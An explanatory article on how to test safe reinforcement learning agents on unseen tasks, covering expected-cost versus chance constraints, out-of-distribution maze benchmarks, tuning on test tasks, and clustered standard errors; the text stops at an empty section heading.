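# Testing safe learning agents on unseen tasks: averages, standard errors and rare violations

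## What does a test of a safe learning agent measure?

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error while staying within a limit on harm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward after each action and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In the safe version, the agent also receives a number called the cost whenever something undesirable happens, such as a robot touching an obstacle or exceeding a speed limit. The user sets a limit on the cost, and the agent should earn as much reward as it can within that limit.

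Most training takes place in simulation, on a set of training tasks. A task is one environment with its own layout, dynamics, reward and cost, such as a maze with fixed obstacles. Users will mostly run the agent on tasks it wasn't trained on, so researchers set some tasks aside, test the trained agent on these held-out tasks, and report its average reward and cost with a standard error. These numbers can be misread, because "within budget" has more than one meaning and the standard error accounts for only some of the reasons the results could have been different.

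### Reward, cost and budget

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2019 as the standard formalism for safe exploration. At each time step the agent observes a state and takes an action. It then receives a reward R and a cost C, and the environment moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to the end or to a time limit of T steps. Two sums describe it:

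- the return, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T
- the episode cost, G_c = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given a budget δ, the standard problem is to find the policy that maximises E[G] subject to E[G_c] ≤ δ. E is the expected value, the average over an unlimited number of episodes.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world called SafeDarkRoom, a 9 × 9 map with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent perceives only its own position. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, which earns a reward of 1, or after 30 steps, so the return is either 0 or 1. Each collision with an obstacle adds 1 to the episode's cost. A budget of 5 therefore allows an average of five collisions per episode.

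Keeping the cost separate from the reward lets a designer state the safety requirement directly, as a budget. The designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but Ray and colleagues argue that there is no general way to work out the right penalty for a desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing at all if it is too large.

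Because of this separation, neither number means much alone in a test. An agent that stands still in SafeDarkRoom has a perfect safety record. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on a larger version of the grid, with a similar result. The method that went over budget least often, in 10.8% of episodes, had not learned to find the goal.

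### Agents that keep learning during the test

A fixed policy maps the current state to an action and stays the same however long it runs, so a hundred episodes on one task are a hundred samples of the same behaviour. An adaptive agent changes its behaviour as it runs, and there are two main ways to build one.

In-context reinforcement learning keeps the network's parameters θ fixed after training. The network takes the current state and a growing history H as inputs, so the policy is π_θ(action | state, H). H holds the states, actions, rewards and costs from every earlier episode on the task and from the current episode so far. In its first episode in a new maze, the agent has to explore. By the twentieth, H contains the places where it collided and perhaps the position of the goal, and a well-trained network uses both.

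Researchers run such an agent in deployments, each a sequence of K episodes on one task. The agent keeps its history between episodes, and the tester clears it before the next deployment. Kwon and colleagues use 50 episodes per deployment in the grid world, 20 in continuous navigation tasks and 10 in locomotion tasks.

Other adaptive agents update the policy itself. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, study algorithms that use a sequence of policies π₁, …, π_K on the test task. The algorithms may violate the constraint during training, which happens in a simulator, but not during testing, which happens in the real world. Ni and Kamgarpour call exploration safe only if every policy in the sequence satisfies the constraint, including the early ones.

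With either design, the agent explores on the user's own task, whereas a conventional agent finishes exploring in the simulator. For conventional agents, Ray and colleagues could measure safety during learning separately from the safety of the final policy. They checked whether the final policy met its constraint, and they computed a cost rate, the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. For an adaptive agent, the test includes both learning and final behaviour. In the algorithm-distillation experiments, Kwon and colleagues average the return over the last three episodes of a deployment, when the agent ought to know the task, but average the cost over all K episodes. This seems right, because slow learning reduces the user's reward, but a collision does as much harm in the first episode as in the last.

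### The safe in-context objective

Moeini and colleagues turn this into a formal objective. Let τₖ be the k-th episode of a deployment on a task that was absent from training. Training should find the parameters θ that

maximise E[G(τ₁) + G(τ₂) + … + G(τ_K)]

subject to E[G_c(τₖ)] ≤ δ for every k from 1 to K.

Because the objective sums the returns, an agent that finds the goal in episode 3 scores better than one that finds it in episode 30. The safety constraint must hold "for every k", so it applies even in the first episode, when the agent is inexperienced.

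*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that steers a trained agent away from actions with high predicted cost. It uses a weaker version of the constraint, which requires only that the expected cost, averaged over the K episodes, stay within δ. Suppose the budget δ is 5 and a deployment has ten episodes, with an expected cost of 23 in the first and 3 in each of the others. The average is (23 + 27)/10 = 5, so the agent meets the weaker constraint. It fails the stronger one because its expected cost in the first episode is more than four times the budget.

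Both versions take the expectation over chance events within a single task. Published results usually average over tasks as well, so an agent can appear to stay within the budget even if it exceeds the budget, in expectation, on some of the mazes.

### Within budget on average, or in each episode

Even the stronger constraint limits only an expected cost. Many users would want something different, for instance that no more than one episode in twenty goes over budget. Researchers call this a chance constraint, and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives a formal version. Leaving out that work's discounting of later costs, it reads

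P(G_c ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − p,

where P denotes probability and p is the violation probability that the user will accept.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example that shows the difference between the two limits. The budget is 25. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have zero cost and 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean cost is 10, which is within budget, but one episode in ten has four times the cost the user allowed. With p = 0.05, the agent satisfies the expected-cost constraint but fails the chance constraint.

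The mean can also exceed the budget when few episodes do. If 99 episodes in 100 have zero cost and one has a cost of 10,000, only 1% of episodes exceed the budget, but the mean is 100. The mean still gives a loose upper bound on the violation probability. Since costs are never negative here, Markov's inequality gives P(G_c ≥ x) ≤ E[G_c]/x, so a mean of 10 implies that at most 40% of episodes have a cost of 25 or more. If the mean equals the budget, the bound is an uninformative 100%.

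The gap also shows up in trained agents. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard safe-learning algorithms on PointGoal1, a simulated task in which a small robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. One of them, constrained policy optimization, had a mean cost of 19 against a budget of 25, averaged over three training runs with 100 test episodes each. The worst tenth of its episodes had a mean cost of 139. Those episodes therefore contributed 13.9 of the 19, nearly three quarters of the total, and the rest averaged about 6. The agent also performed poorly on the task, with a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25.

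The best behaviour can depend on how cost is limited. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example with a budget of 0.5. One action always has a cost of 0.5, while the other has an average cost of 0.5 but sometimes has no cost and sometimes exceeds the budget. An algorithm that limits expected cost chooses the second action. If the episode stops as soon as the agent exceeds the budget, the first action is better, with an expected reward of 0.5 compared with 0.4 for the second.

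Similar objections to constraints on expected cost come from quite different applications. For agents that serve users over several turns, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) argues that such a constraint does not directly capture whether an individual request stays within its budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

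So an agent could satisfy the safe in-context objective perfectly and still exceed its budget in many episodes. Kwon and colleagues consider mean cost insufficient for this reason. In the algorithm-distillation work, they add the violation rate (the share of episodes over budget) and the excess cost (the average amount over budget, counting compliant episodes as zero).

### Chance in the test, and how to express it

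Repeating the whole test from scratch will give different numbers. Retraining with a new random seed changes the network's initial parameters and its training experience, which produces a different agent. A new draw of mazes may be easier or harder. Two deployments of the same agent on the same maze can also diverge, because an early lucky find changes what the agent does afterwards and because the tester may draw a new budget for each deployment. Single episodes vary with the starting state, the agent's random choice of actions and any randomness in the environment.

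The counts at these levels can be very unequal. In the grid world, Kwon and colleagues use three training runs, 32 test tasks, 15 deployments per task and 50 episodes per deployment. That makes 3 × 32 × 15 × 50 = 72,000 episodes for each method, from three trained agents and 32 mazes.

Three statistical terms describe such variation. Take n results x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄.

- The standard deviation, s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)), measures how far individual results typically lie from their average.
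- The standard error estimates how far the average itself would typically move if somebody repeated the test. For n independent results it is s/√n.
- A confidence interval is a range computed so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. With a reasonably large n, the average plus or minus two standard errors is roughly a 95% interval. One standard error either side gives only about 68%.

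Tetteh and Fleming's illustrative policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10, so the average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 30. If the 100 episodes are independent, the standard error is 30/√100 = 3, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16, entirely below the budget of 25. If the tester ran 400 episodes and found the same mix, the standard error would halve to 1.5 and the interval would shrink to about 7 to 13. The mean would be estimated more precisely, but the agent would be no safer, because one episode in ten would still have a cost of 100.

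The standard error formula s/√n also assumes that the n results are independent. Fifty episodes in one maze share its obstacles, so they provide less information than one episode in each of fifty mazes. Setting n to the number of episodes can therefore make the standard error far too small.

### A typical published result

The main figure in Kwon and colleagues' shielding paper, for example, plots return and cost at every episode of the deployment in each of five environments, averaged over 100 held-out tasks, with a shaded band for the standard error of the mean. In SafeDarkRoom, the filtered agent has a mean return of 0.90 and a mean cost of 0.87 collisions per episode, compared with 0.62 and 1.66 for the unfiltered agent. A separate table gives standard errors of 0.034 and 0.010 for the two costs, so the difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance in which mazes were sampled,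 and the filter does lower average cost on tasks like these.

Budgets in this environment ranged from 1 to 15, so a mean of 0.87 collisions is below even the smallest. But that mean could come from episodes that nearly all have zero or one collision, or from one episode in ten with eight or nine. The curve does not distinguish these cases, so the violation rate remains unknown. It also doesn't show how collisions vary among tasks. A smoothly falling average may mean that the agent improves steadily in every maze, or that it masters most mazes quickly and keeps failing in a few.

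It is unclear what n the standard error is based on. According to the table, its figures cover 50 episodes and 100 evaluation rollouts. If n is 100, the standard error of 0.034 implies a standard deviation of 0.34 between whole rollouts. If n is 5,000, the standard deviation is about 2.4 between single episodes, which is easily wide enough to allow violations at the smaller budgets. It is also unclear how much the result would change with a new training run. An error band over tasks can be narrow even when a second agent, trained in the same way from another seed, would behave quite differently.

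Performance on the held-out mazes may not carry over to other kinds of change. These mazes have their goals and obstacles mostly near the edges, while the training mazes had them near the centre. Performance may also worsen in longer deployments. In the same paper, Kwon and colleagues ran the filtered agent for 100 episodes on a continuous navigation task, although its training histories had covered about 20. The mean cost rose from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at episode 100, and the return fell by almost half.

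## What makes a held-out task out of distribution?

How much a good result on a held-out task means depends on how the designer chose the task. For mazes like those of SafeDarkRoom, the designer has three options:

- The agent can run in its training mazes again. This shows whether training worked at all.
- The designer can run the same random maze generator again. The new mazes have obstacles in different places but follow the same overall pattern, so they show whether the agent learned something general or memorised particular mazes.
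- The designer can change the generator, for instance by moving most obstacles to the edges. Only these mazes are out of distribution.

Suppose an agent has 1.0 collisions per episode in its training mazes, 1.6 in new mazes from the same generator and 3.0 in mazes from a changed generator. Of the total increase of 2.0, 0.6 is due to the mazes being new and 1.4 to the change in generator. A tester who skipped the new mazes from the same generator would see only the total, and couldn't tell whether the agent needs more training mazes or more varied ones.

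"Unseen" by itself is a weak condition. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to place 25 obstacles on 81 cells, so almost every maze a generator produces is new.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Earlier work on in-context reinforcement learning placed goals at random over the whole map and made sure that no test goal was also a training goal. Moeini and colleagues object to this with the example of a chessboard. If all training goals are on black squares, a goal on a white square is unseen, but each white square has black neighbours. An agent that can reach the neighbours can probably reach the white square by combining what it learned for them. This is interpolation, or handling a new case that lies between familiar ones. Extrapolation is handling a case beyond the range of the training tasks, such as a goal in the right half of the board when all training goals were in the left half.

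Moeini and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Kirk and colleagues for this point. The survey covers zero-shot generalisation, meaning performance in new environments without further training. Most research in this area measured reward. According to *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), it had largely not examined whether agents still satisfy safety constraints after a shift. Several benchmarks from 2026 now test this directly.

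Interpolation and extrapolation are easiest to tell apart when tasks differ in a single number, such as a speed limit. A maze with a goal and 25 obstacles is harder to classify. Its goal may be in a familiar region while its obstacles form a pattern unlike any in training, so the maze requires interpolation for the goal and perhaps extrapolation for the obstacles.

### Moving obstacles from the centre to the edge

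Moeini and colleagues shift most goals and obstacles from the centre to the edge in order to force extrapolation, since the agent always starts at the centre. They use the same construction in SafeDarkRoom and in SafeDarkMujoco, a continuous version in which a simulated robot can't sense the goal or the obstacles from a distance. If d is a cell's distance from the centre, the probability of placing an obstacle there is

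- in training, proportional to exp(−αd)
- in testing, proportional to exp(+αd)

The parameter α sets the strength of the preference, and Moeini and colleagues use α = 0.5. On the 9 × 9 grid, the centre has a weight of exp(0) = 1 under both rules. A corner is √32 ≈ 5.66 cells away, so its weight is exp(−2.83) ≈ 0.059 in training and exp(2.83) ≈ 16.9 in testing. Dividing each weight by the sum over all 81 cells (18.1 in training, 538.6 in testing) gives the probability that a single obstacle lands in a given cell:

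| Cell | Distance d | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 5.5% | 0.19% |
| Two cells from the centre, in a straight line | 2 | 2.0% | 0.50% |
| Middle of an edge | 4 | 0.75% | 1.4% |
| Corner | 5.66 | 0.33% | 3.1% |

A corner is nearly ten times as likely to receive an obstacle in testing as in training, and the centre is about thirty times less likely. The average distance of obstacles from the centre rises from 2.6 cells in training to 4.1 in testing. The shift is substantial, but the distributions still overlap a lot. The 37 cells closest to the centre receive 72% of obstacles in training and 23% in testing. The difference between these shares, 0.49, is the total variation distance, a standard measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

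Moeini and colleagues prove that the total variation distance approaches 1 as α goes to infinity. As α increases, the training weight of every cell except the centre shrinks towards zero, so the training probability concentrates on the centre. The test probability concentrates on the four corners, since the farthest cells outweigh all others. The centre and the corners don't overlap, so the distance is exactly 1 in the limit. Moeini and colleagues also show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, goes to infinity.

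The proof is correct but gives little information about the benchmark, because it would apply equally to an experiment with α = 0.01, where the two distributions are almost the same. In the limit, every training obstacle would be on the agent's starting cell, and there would be no maze to learn. The relevant number is the distance between the distributions at the α used, which is 0.49 for a single obstacle.

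Moeini and colleagues define d as the Euclidean distance but use its square in the proof. With squared distance and α = 0.5, the four corners would receive 94% of the test probability and the total variation distance would be 0.999. Anyone reproducing the benchmark should check which version the released code uses.

However, the agent faces whole mazes rather than single obstacles, and many small differences add up. If we treat the 25 obstacles as independent draws with the Euclidean version, the total variation distance between the distributions of complete layouts is at least 0.99. Somebody who looked at a maze could therefore nearly always tell which generator produced it.

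But this still doesn't measure how hard the test is. If every test maze had walls of a new colour, the total variation distance would be exactly 1, yet an agent that perceives only its own position would behave as before. A statistical distance measures how easily we can tell two sets of tasks apart, but the tester wants to know how much worse the agent does. To find that out, the tester has to run the agent on new mazes from both generators.

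The construction also doesn't guarantee extrapolation for every test maze. In the algorithm-distillation experiments, Kwon and colleagues use a 13 × 13 grid with 50 obstacles, again with α = 0.5. They train on 103 goal positions, which cover 61% of the grid's 169 cells, and test on 32 others. Even if the training goals were packed as tightly as possible around the centre, they would extend 5.8 cells outwards, and the middle of each edge is only 6 cells away. Many test goals must therefore be close to a training goal, and finding them may need little more than interpolation. Goals in the corners are the main exception. The obstacle maps are also new and edge-heavy, so the test is still harder than a chessboard split, but probably less extreme than readers would expect from the phrase "out of distribution".

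For continuous navigation, Kwon and colleagues use α = 0.2, with 128 training layouts and 30 test layouts. At this value the density changes by a factor of exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 for each unit of distance. Over four units the factor is 2.2, compared with 7.4 at α = 0.5. The effect of a given α therefore depends on the size of the arena.

### Unseen speed limits

In the locomotion tasks, a simulated robot runs forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a hidden speed limit, which varies from task to task. Moeini and colleagues set the limit by multiplying a default speed by a factor between 0.5 and 1.0, in steps of 0.05, and hold out some of these factors for testing. A held-out factor of 0.75 would typically lie between training factors of 0.70 and 0.80. Kwon and colleagues use a wider range, from 0.5 to 2.0, with 64 factors for training and 30 others for testing. If the training factors are evenly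 spread, neighbouring ones are about 0.02 apart.

This is interpolation, so Moeini and colleagues call these tasks "unseen in-distribution" and more straightforward than the mazes. But in the captions of their main figures, they describe the evaluation tasks in all environments as out of distribution, which could mislead someone who only looks at the curves.

A test of extrapolation would need limits outside the training range. Limits below the range seem more important for safety than limits above it. With a factor of 0.3, the agent would incur costs at speeds that were safe in every training task, possibly from the first second of the first episode.

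In-distribution tasks aren't always easier for the agent. Moeini and colleagues tested safe algorithm distillation, which trains a network to imitate the learning histories of a conventional safe-learning algorithm. The method adapted reasonably well in the shifted mazes of SafeDarkRoom, but on the locomotion task with a four-legged robot, its cost rose and its return fell as the deployment went on. Distribution shift can't explain that failure, because the test speed limits came from the training range. Since all the held-out mazes were shifted, the results also don't show how much of any failure in the mazes is due to the shift.

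### What the average leaves out

When a tester draws 100 edge-heavy mazes and averages the agent's cost, the average and its standard error apply only to mazes from the same generator. With 10,000 mazes, the tester would know that average very precisely but would know no more about mazes with twice as many obstacles or a slippery floor. Formal guarantees for new tasks have the same limitation if they assume that the task distribution stays the same.

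An experiment in *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. *CORE-RL* proposes a procedure for testing agents whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. One of its agents, trained with the TRPO-Lagrangian algorithm, drives a simulated car to a series of goals among hazards. Unlike the in-context agents, this agent doesn't learn during the test. An episode counts as a failure if the agent doesn't complete the task or the cost exceeds 100.

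In 10,000 episodes under normal conditions, the agent failed 4.6% of the time, with a standard error of √(0.046 × 0.954/10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. When GS and colleagues added random noise to the agent's observations, at an intensity of 5% of each observation's range, the agent failed in 74% of episodes. That is more than 300 standard errors from the original estimate, which was valid for a car with perfect sensors.

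### Three ways to broaden a test

One response is to test several kinds of shift. Besides noisy observations, GS and colleagues tried noisy actions, changes of 25% in the car's mass and friction, delayed commands and different layouts. With the changes in mass and friction, the same agent's failure rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3%, so a tester who had tried only these would have called the agent robust. Some shifts even helped. Another agent, trained with the standard algorithm PPO and no safety constraint, went over budget in 19.5% of episodes normally but in only 12.4% when its commands took effect five time steps late. Such results are hard to predict, which is a good reason to try many shifts, but designers can include only the shifts they think of.

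Another response is to vary the severity of a shift. GS and colleagues combine three levels of observation noise with three levels of action noise and run 10,000 episodes for each of the nine combinations. With Gaussian noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian agent had these failure rates:

| Observation noise | No action noise | 5% action noise | 10% action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
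| 5% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| 10% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

They use the upper bound on the failure probability for each combination in such a grid to map the region where the agent is reliable enough to use, which they call its operational design domain. Observation noise greatly affects how reliable this agent is, while action noise has little effect. The grid is too coarse to show how much observation noise makes the agent unreliable, so a buyer whose sensors have 1% noise would want additional levels between 0 and 5%.

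The designer may also misjudge severity. GS and colleagues tested the car on layouts labelled nominal, mild and hard. The PPO agent went over budget in 20% of episodes on the nominal layouts, 91% on the mild ones and 68% on the hard ones. It seems safer to order the levels by a physical quantity, such as the amount of noise, and then judge from the results which are hard.

In a graded test, too, an agent's cost can be low because it has stopped doing its task. On a running task with a four-legged robot, observation noise of 5% reduced another PPO agent's rate of going over budget from 98% to zero, but raised its rate of failing the task from 16% of episodes to 86%.

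The maze benchmarks could use graded severity with little extra work, because α already controls how severe the shift is. On the 9 × 9 grid, obstacles are on average 2.6 cells from the centre under the training rule, 3.4 if all cells are equally likely and 4.1 under the test rule. Running the agent at several values of α between the training and test settings would show whether collisions increase gradually or suddenly, and running it at the training setting would provide the missing in-distribution result.

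The remaining response is to model the test tasks on a real application. Kwon and colleagues' diabetes testbed simulates patients whose blood sugar depends on meals, insulin, exercise and individual physiology. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, but the patient may not follow the advice. Patients differ in traits the agent can't observe, such as insulin sensitivity. For each combination of diabetes type and age group, the agent trains on one patient and is tested on nine others. The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A separate risk index penalises dangerously low values more heavily than high ones.

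Kwon and colleagues trained agents with eight safe-learning algorithms, aiming for a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. On average, seven of the eight met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. PPO-Lagrangian's time in range, for example, fell from 85.3% to 75.2%, while its risk index rose from 4.1 to 6.2. The eighth algorithm's time in range rose by 2 points, but it had been only 37% on the training patients.

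These results are easier to interpret than collisions in a grid world because doctors use time in range as a measure. However, the agent trained on a single patient, so the test can't include new patients from the training distribution, and every other patient counts as out of distribution. If the agent had trained on five patients, we might describe the remaining five as ordinary held-out cases from the same population. The observed drop could therefore reflect too little variety in training more than anything unusual about the test patients. The test episodes also last seven days instead of the one day used in training, so a comparison with one-day results would mix two kinds of shift.

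Even on realistic tasks, results depend on what the designer sampled. Kwon and colleagues also tested a filter that predicts blood sugar and steers the agent away from risky recommendations. For PPO-Lagrangian, the filter increased time in range by 14.2 percentage points for type 2 patients with an insulin pump, 8.1 points for type 1 patients and 4.5 points for type 2 patients without a pump. The average is 8.9 points, but a clinic that mostly treats patients without pumps should expect about half of that. The filter also made blood sugar more variable in this group. All the patients come from one simulator. Kwon and colleagues note that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the filter's predictions, and they recommend stress tests with noise and rare events.

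I think the three approaches work best together. A tester can use realistic tasks to learn which shifts matter, a broad set of shifts to find unexpected weaknesses, and then a graded test to find the point at which the agent fails.

### Tuning on the test tasks

All of this assumes that the developers didn't use the test tasks to improve the agent. Most methods have settings that developers must choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of a safety penalty. If they try many settings on the test tasks and report the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

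Suppose researchers compare 20 settings that all have a true violation rate of 10%, and the test estimates each rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 6.3% on average. If the researchers report the agent with that estimate, it will appear to violate its budget about a third less often than it really does, and its standard error does not account for this bias.

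A larger test reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't solve another problem with tuning on shifted tasks. The edge-heavy mazes are meant to test how the agent copes with a change that its training didn't cover. Developers who tune on them choose settings that suit edge-heavy mazes. The agent may then really do well on new mazes of this kind, but its performance after some other change is as uncertain as before.

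Kwon and colleagues took precautions against tuning on the test tasks in the algorithm-distillation work. Their method penalises actions with a high predicted cost, and the strength of the penalty can rise during a deployment up to a maximum. They set this maximum separately for each environment by trying fixed penalties on training tasks and taking the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it had with no penalty. They chose the step size once, in the grid world, and reused it in the other four environments. They also evaluated the final version of each network, after 100,000 updates, instead of picking the intermediate version that did best on the test mazes, which would have been another way to tune on them.

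The drawback of this caution is that settings chosen on centre-heavy mazes may work poorly on edge-heavy ones. As a compromise, developers could create a separate set of validation tasks with their own distribution shift, such as mazes with obstacles spread evenly over the map. They could tune on these as much as they like and run the edge-heavy mazes only once, at the end.

Information can also leak without anyone running a test maze. Once a benchmark is public, researchers know that its goals tend to be near the edge, and they may come to prefer agents that search outwards. Over several papers, a field can adapt to one benchmark even if each team follows the rules. In the diabetes paper, Kwon and colleagues list this kind of overfitting as a risk of their own testbed, since it could favour simulator scores over the safety of real patients. New mazes from the same generator would not help,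 because their goals would also tend to be near the edge. The benchmark's maintainers would have to change the generator and keep the new rule private until developers had submitted their agents.

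## Why should the task, and not the episode, be the unit of analysis?

After choosing the held-out mazes and finishing the tuning, the tester still has to decide what counts as one result. Suppose the tester runs an agent in 30 mazes, with 15 deployments in each, and calls a deployment a failure if its average cost exceeds the budget. The agent fails in 45 of the 450 deployments, or 10%. If the deployments were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 7% to 13%.

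Very different agents could produce these 45 failures. One agent might fail occasionally in every maze because of unlucky early exploration. Another might fail in all 15 deployments in three mazes, where obstacles crowd the starting cell, and never in the other 27. One deployment per maze would then have given the same information as fifteen, so the evidence about new mazes would be 3 failures in 30, with an interval from about 2% to 27%.

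Most agents probably fall somewhere in between, since deployments in the same maze share its obstacles. The user's maze will be new, so the number of mazes tested limits what the tester can learn, however often the agent runs in each.

### Successive episodes are not repetitions

A conventional agent behaves the same way in every episode in a maze, but an adaptive agent changes as its history grows. In the algorithm-distillation experiments of Kwon and colleagues, the cost on both running tasks dropped sharply after the first episode, and in the grid world it fell over the deployment.

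An agent is deployed in a maze for five episodes, with costs of 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2. The average is 4, and the formula s/√n gives a standard error of 1.1. But if the agent learns at the same pace every time, a second deployment in the same maze will have the same five costs and the same average. The standard error of 1.1 then comes entirely from the fall in costs as the agent learns, even though the average doesn't vary between deployments.

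The error can also go the other way. If the agent happens to find the goal in the second episode, it can take a known safe path in all the later ones, so one lucky discovery lowers the cost of many episodes. A-Lag (action-level Lagrangian), the penalty method of Kwon and colleagues, also links episodes, because after each one it adjusts the strength of the penalty in proportion to the difference between the episode's cost and the budget. An episode over budget should therefore make the agent more cautious in the next one.

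No simple correction covers all these effects, so it is safer to reduce each deployment to a single number, such as its average cost or its share of violations, and treat that number as one result. The tester can still draw a learning curve by averaging the first episodes of all deployments, then the second episodes, and so on.

### The variance of the overall mean

Suppose researchers train S agents from different random seeds and run every agent on the same T tasks, with m deployments for each pair of agent and task. A simple model of the result of deployment j of agent s on task t is

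Y_stj = μ + a_s + b_t + c_st + e_stj

- μ is the expected result over all the training runs and tasks that the researchers could have drawn.
- a_s is the effect of the training run. It is positive if agent s has higher costs than other agents on average. Its variance is σ_S².
- b_t is the effect of the task, which is positive if all agents tend to have high costs there. Its variance is σ_T².
- c_st is the effect of the combination, for instance if agent s finds task t unusually hard. Its variance is σ_ST².
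- e_stj is chance within a single deployment, with variance σ_e². In the experiments of Kwon and colleagues it includes the budget, which they draw anew for each deployment.

All of these effects have mean zero and are independent of each other. The overall mean Ȳ adds up STm results and divides by STm. Each a_s occurs in Tm of these results, so the mean contains an average of only S different values. An average of n independent values with variance σ² has variance σ²/n, so the training runs contribute σ_S²/S. By the same reasoning, the mean contains T different task effects, ST different combination effects and STm different chance effects. Variances of independent quantities add up, so

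Var(Ȳ) = σ_S²/S + σ_T²/T + σ_ST²/(ST) + σ_e²/(STm).

The number of deployments m appears only in the term for chance. As m grows without limit, that term goes to zero and the other three do not change.

Suppose σ_S² = 0.1, σ_T² = 2, σ_ST² = 1 and σ_e² = 7, with 3 training runs and 30 tasks. With one deployment per pair of training run and task, the standard error of the mean is 0.43 collisions. With 15 deployments per pair it is 0.34, and with unlimited deployments it would still be 0.33. A researcher who treated all 3 × 30 × 15 = 1,350 deployments as independent would report about 0.09.

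### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A user who plans to run one particular trained agent isn't concerned with how other training runs might have turned out. For that agent, the a_s term is simply part of its true performance. Its mean over T tasks has variance

(σ_T² + σ_ST²)/T + σ_e²/(Tm).

Let σ² = σ_T² + σ_ST² + σ_e² be the total variance of a single deployment. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of this variance that comes from the task:

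ρ = (σ_T² + σ_ST²)/σ².

ρ is also the correlation between the results of two deployments on the same task. If ρ is 0, the choice of maze makes no difference. If ρ is 1, every deployment in a maze gives the same result, as with the agent that always failed in three mazes.

Substituting ρσ² for the task variance and (1 − ρ)σ² for the chance variance gives

ρσ²/T + (1 − ρ)σ²/(Tm) = σ²/(Tm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

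The factor σ²/(Tm) would be the variance if all Tm deployments were independent. The other factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which measures how much clustering inflates the variance.

With 30 tasks, 15 deployments each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2. The 450 deployments are therefore worth about 450/5.2 ≈ 87 independent ones, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √5.2 ≈ 2.3. More deployments in the same 30 mazes would add very little:

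| Deployments per task | Total deployments | Design effect | Equivalent independent deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.2 | 68 |
| 15 | 450 | 5.2 | 87 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 15.7 | 96 |
| 200 | 6,000 | 60.7 | 99 |

The limit is T/ρ, which is 100 here.

Kwon and colleagues don't report ρ for their tasks, so 0.3 is an assumption, but tests of language models suggest that it is a reasonable one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared naive standard errors with standard errors that allow for clustering on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The squared ratio of the two standard errors estimates the design effect, from which we can work out ρ if we treat the clusters as equal in size:

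| Benchmark | Questions per cluster | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

Even a low correlation matters when each task has many deployments. With ρ = 0.09 and m = 15, the design effect is still 2.3.

The average score does not indicate ρ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical framework for AI evaluations in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the framework, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. In one set, which involves reading simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each problem, but their scores differed a lot between problems. In the other, which involves judging whether arguments are valid, they were less consistent on each problem, and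 their scores differed less between problems. Repeating problems would therefore be more useful for the arguments than for the tables.

### The mazes in the test and mazes like them

NIST separates two quantities that a test might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For a safe agent, these correspond to the average cost in the 30 test mazes and the average cost in all mazes from the same generator.

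If a tester wants to know only about the 30 test mazes, differences between mazes add no uncertainty, since any repetition of the test would use the same mazes. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance within deployments, so the variance is (1 − ρ)σ²/(Tm). With ρ = 0.3, the naive standard error is then about 20% too large. For conclusions about mazes in general, it is less than half the correct value.

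Claims about safety on unseen tasks concern mazes in general. The 30 test mazes matter mainly as a sample, because nobody will use the agent in them.

### How to compute a clustered standard error

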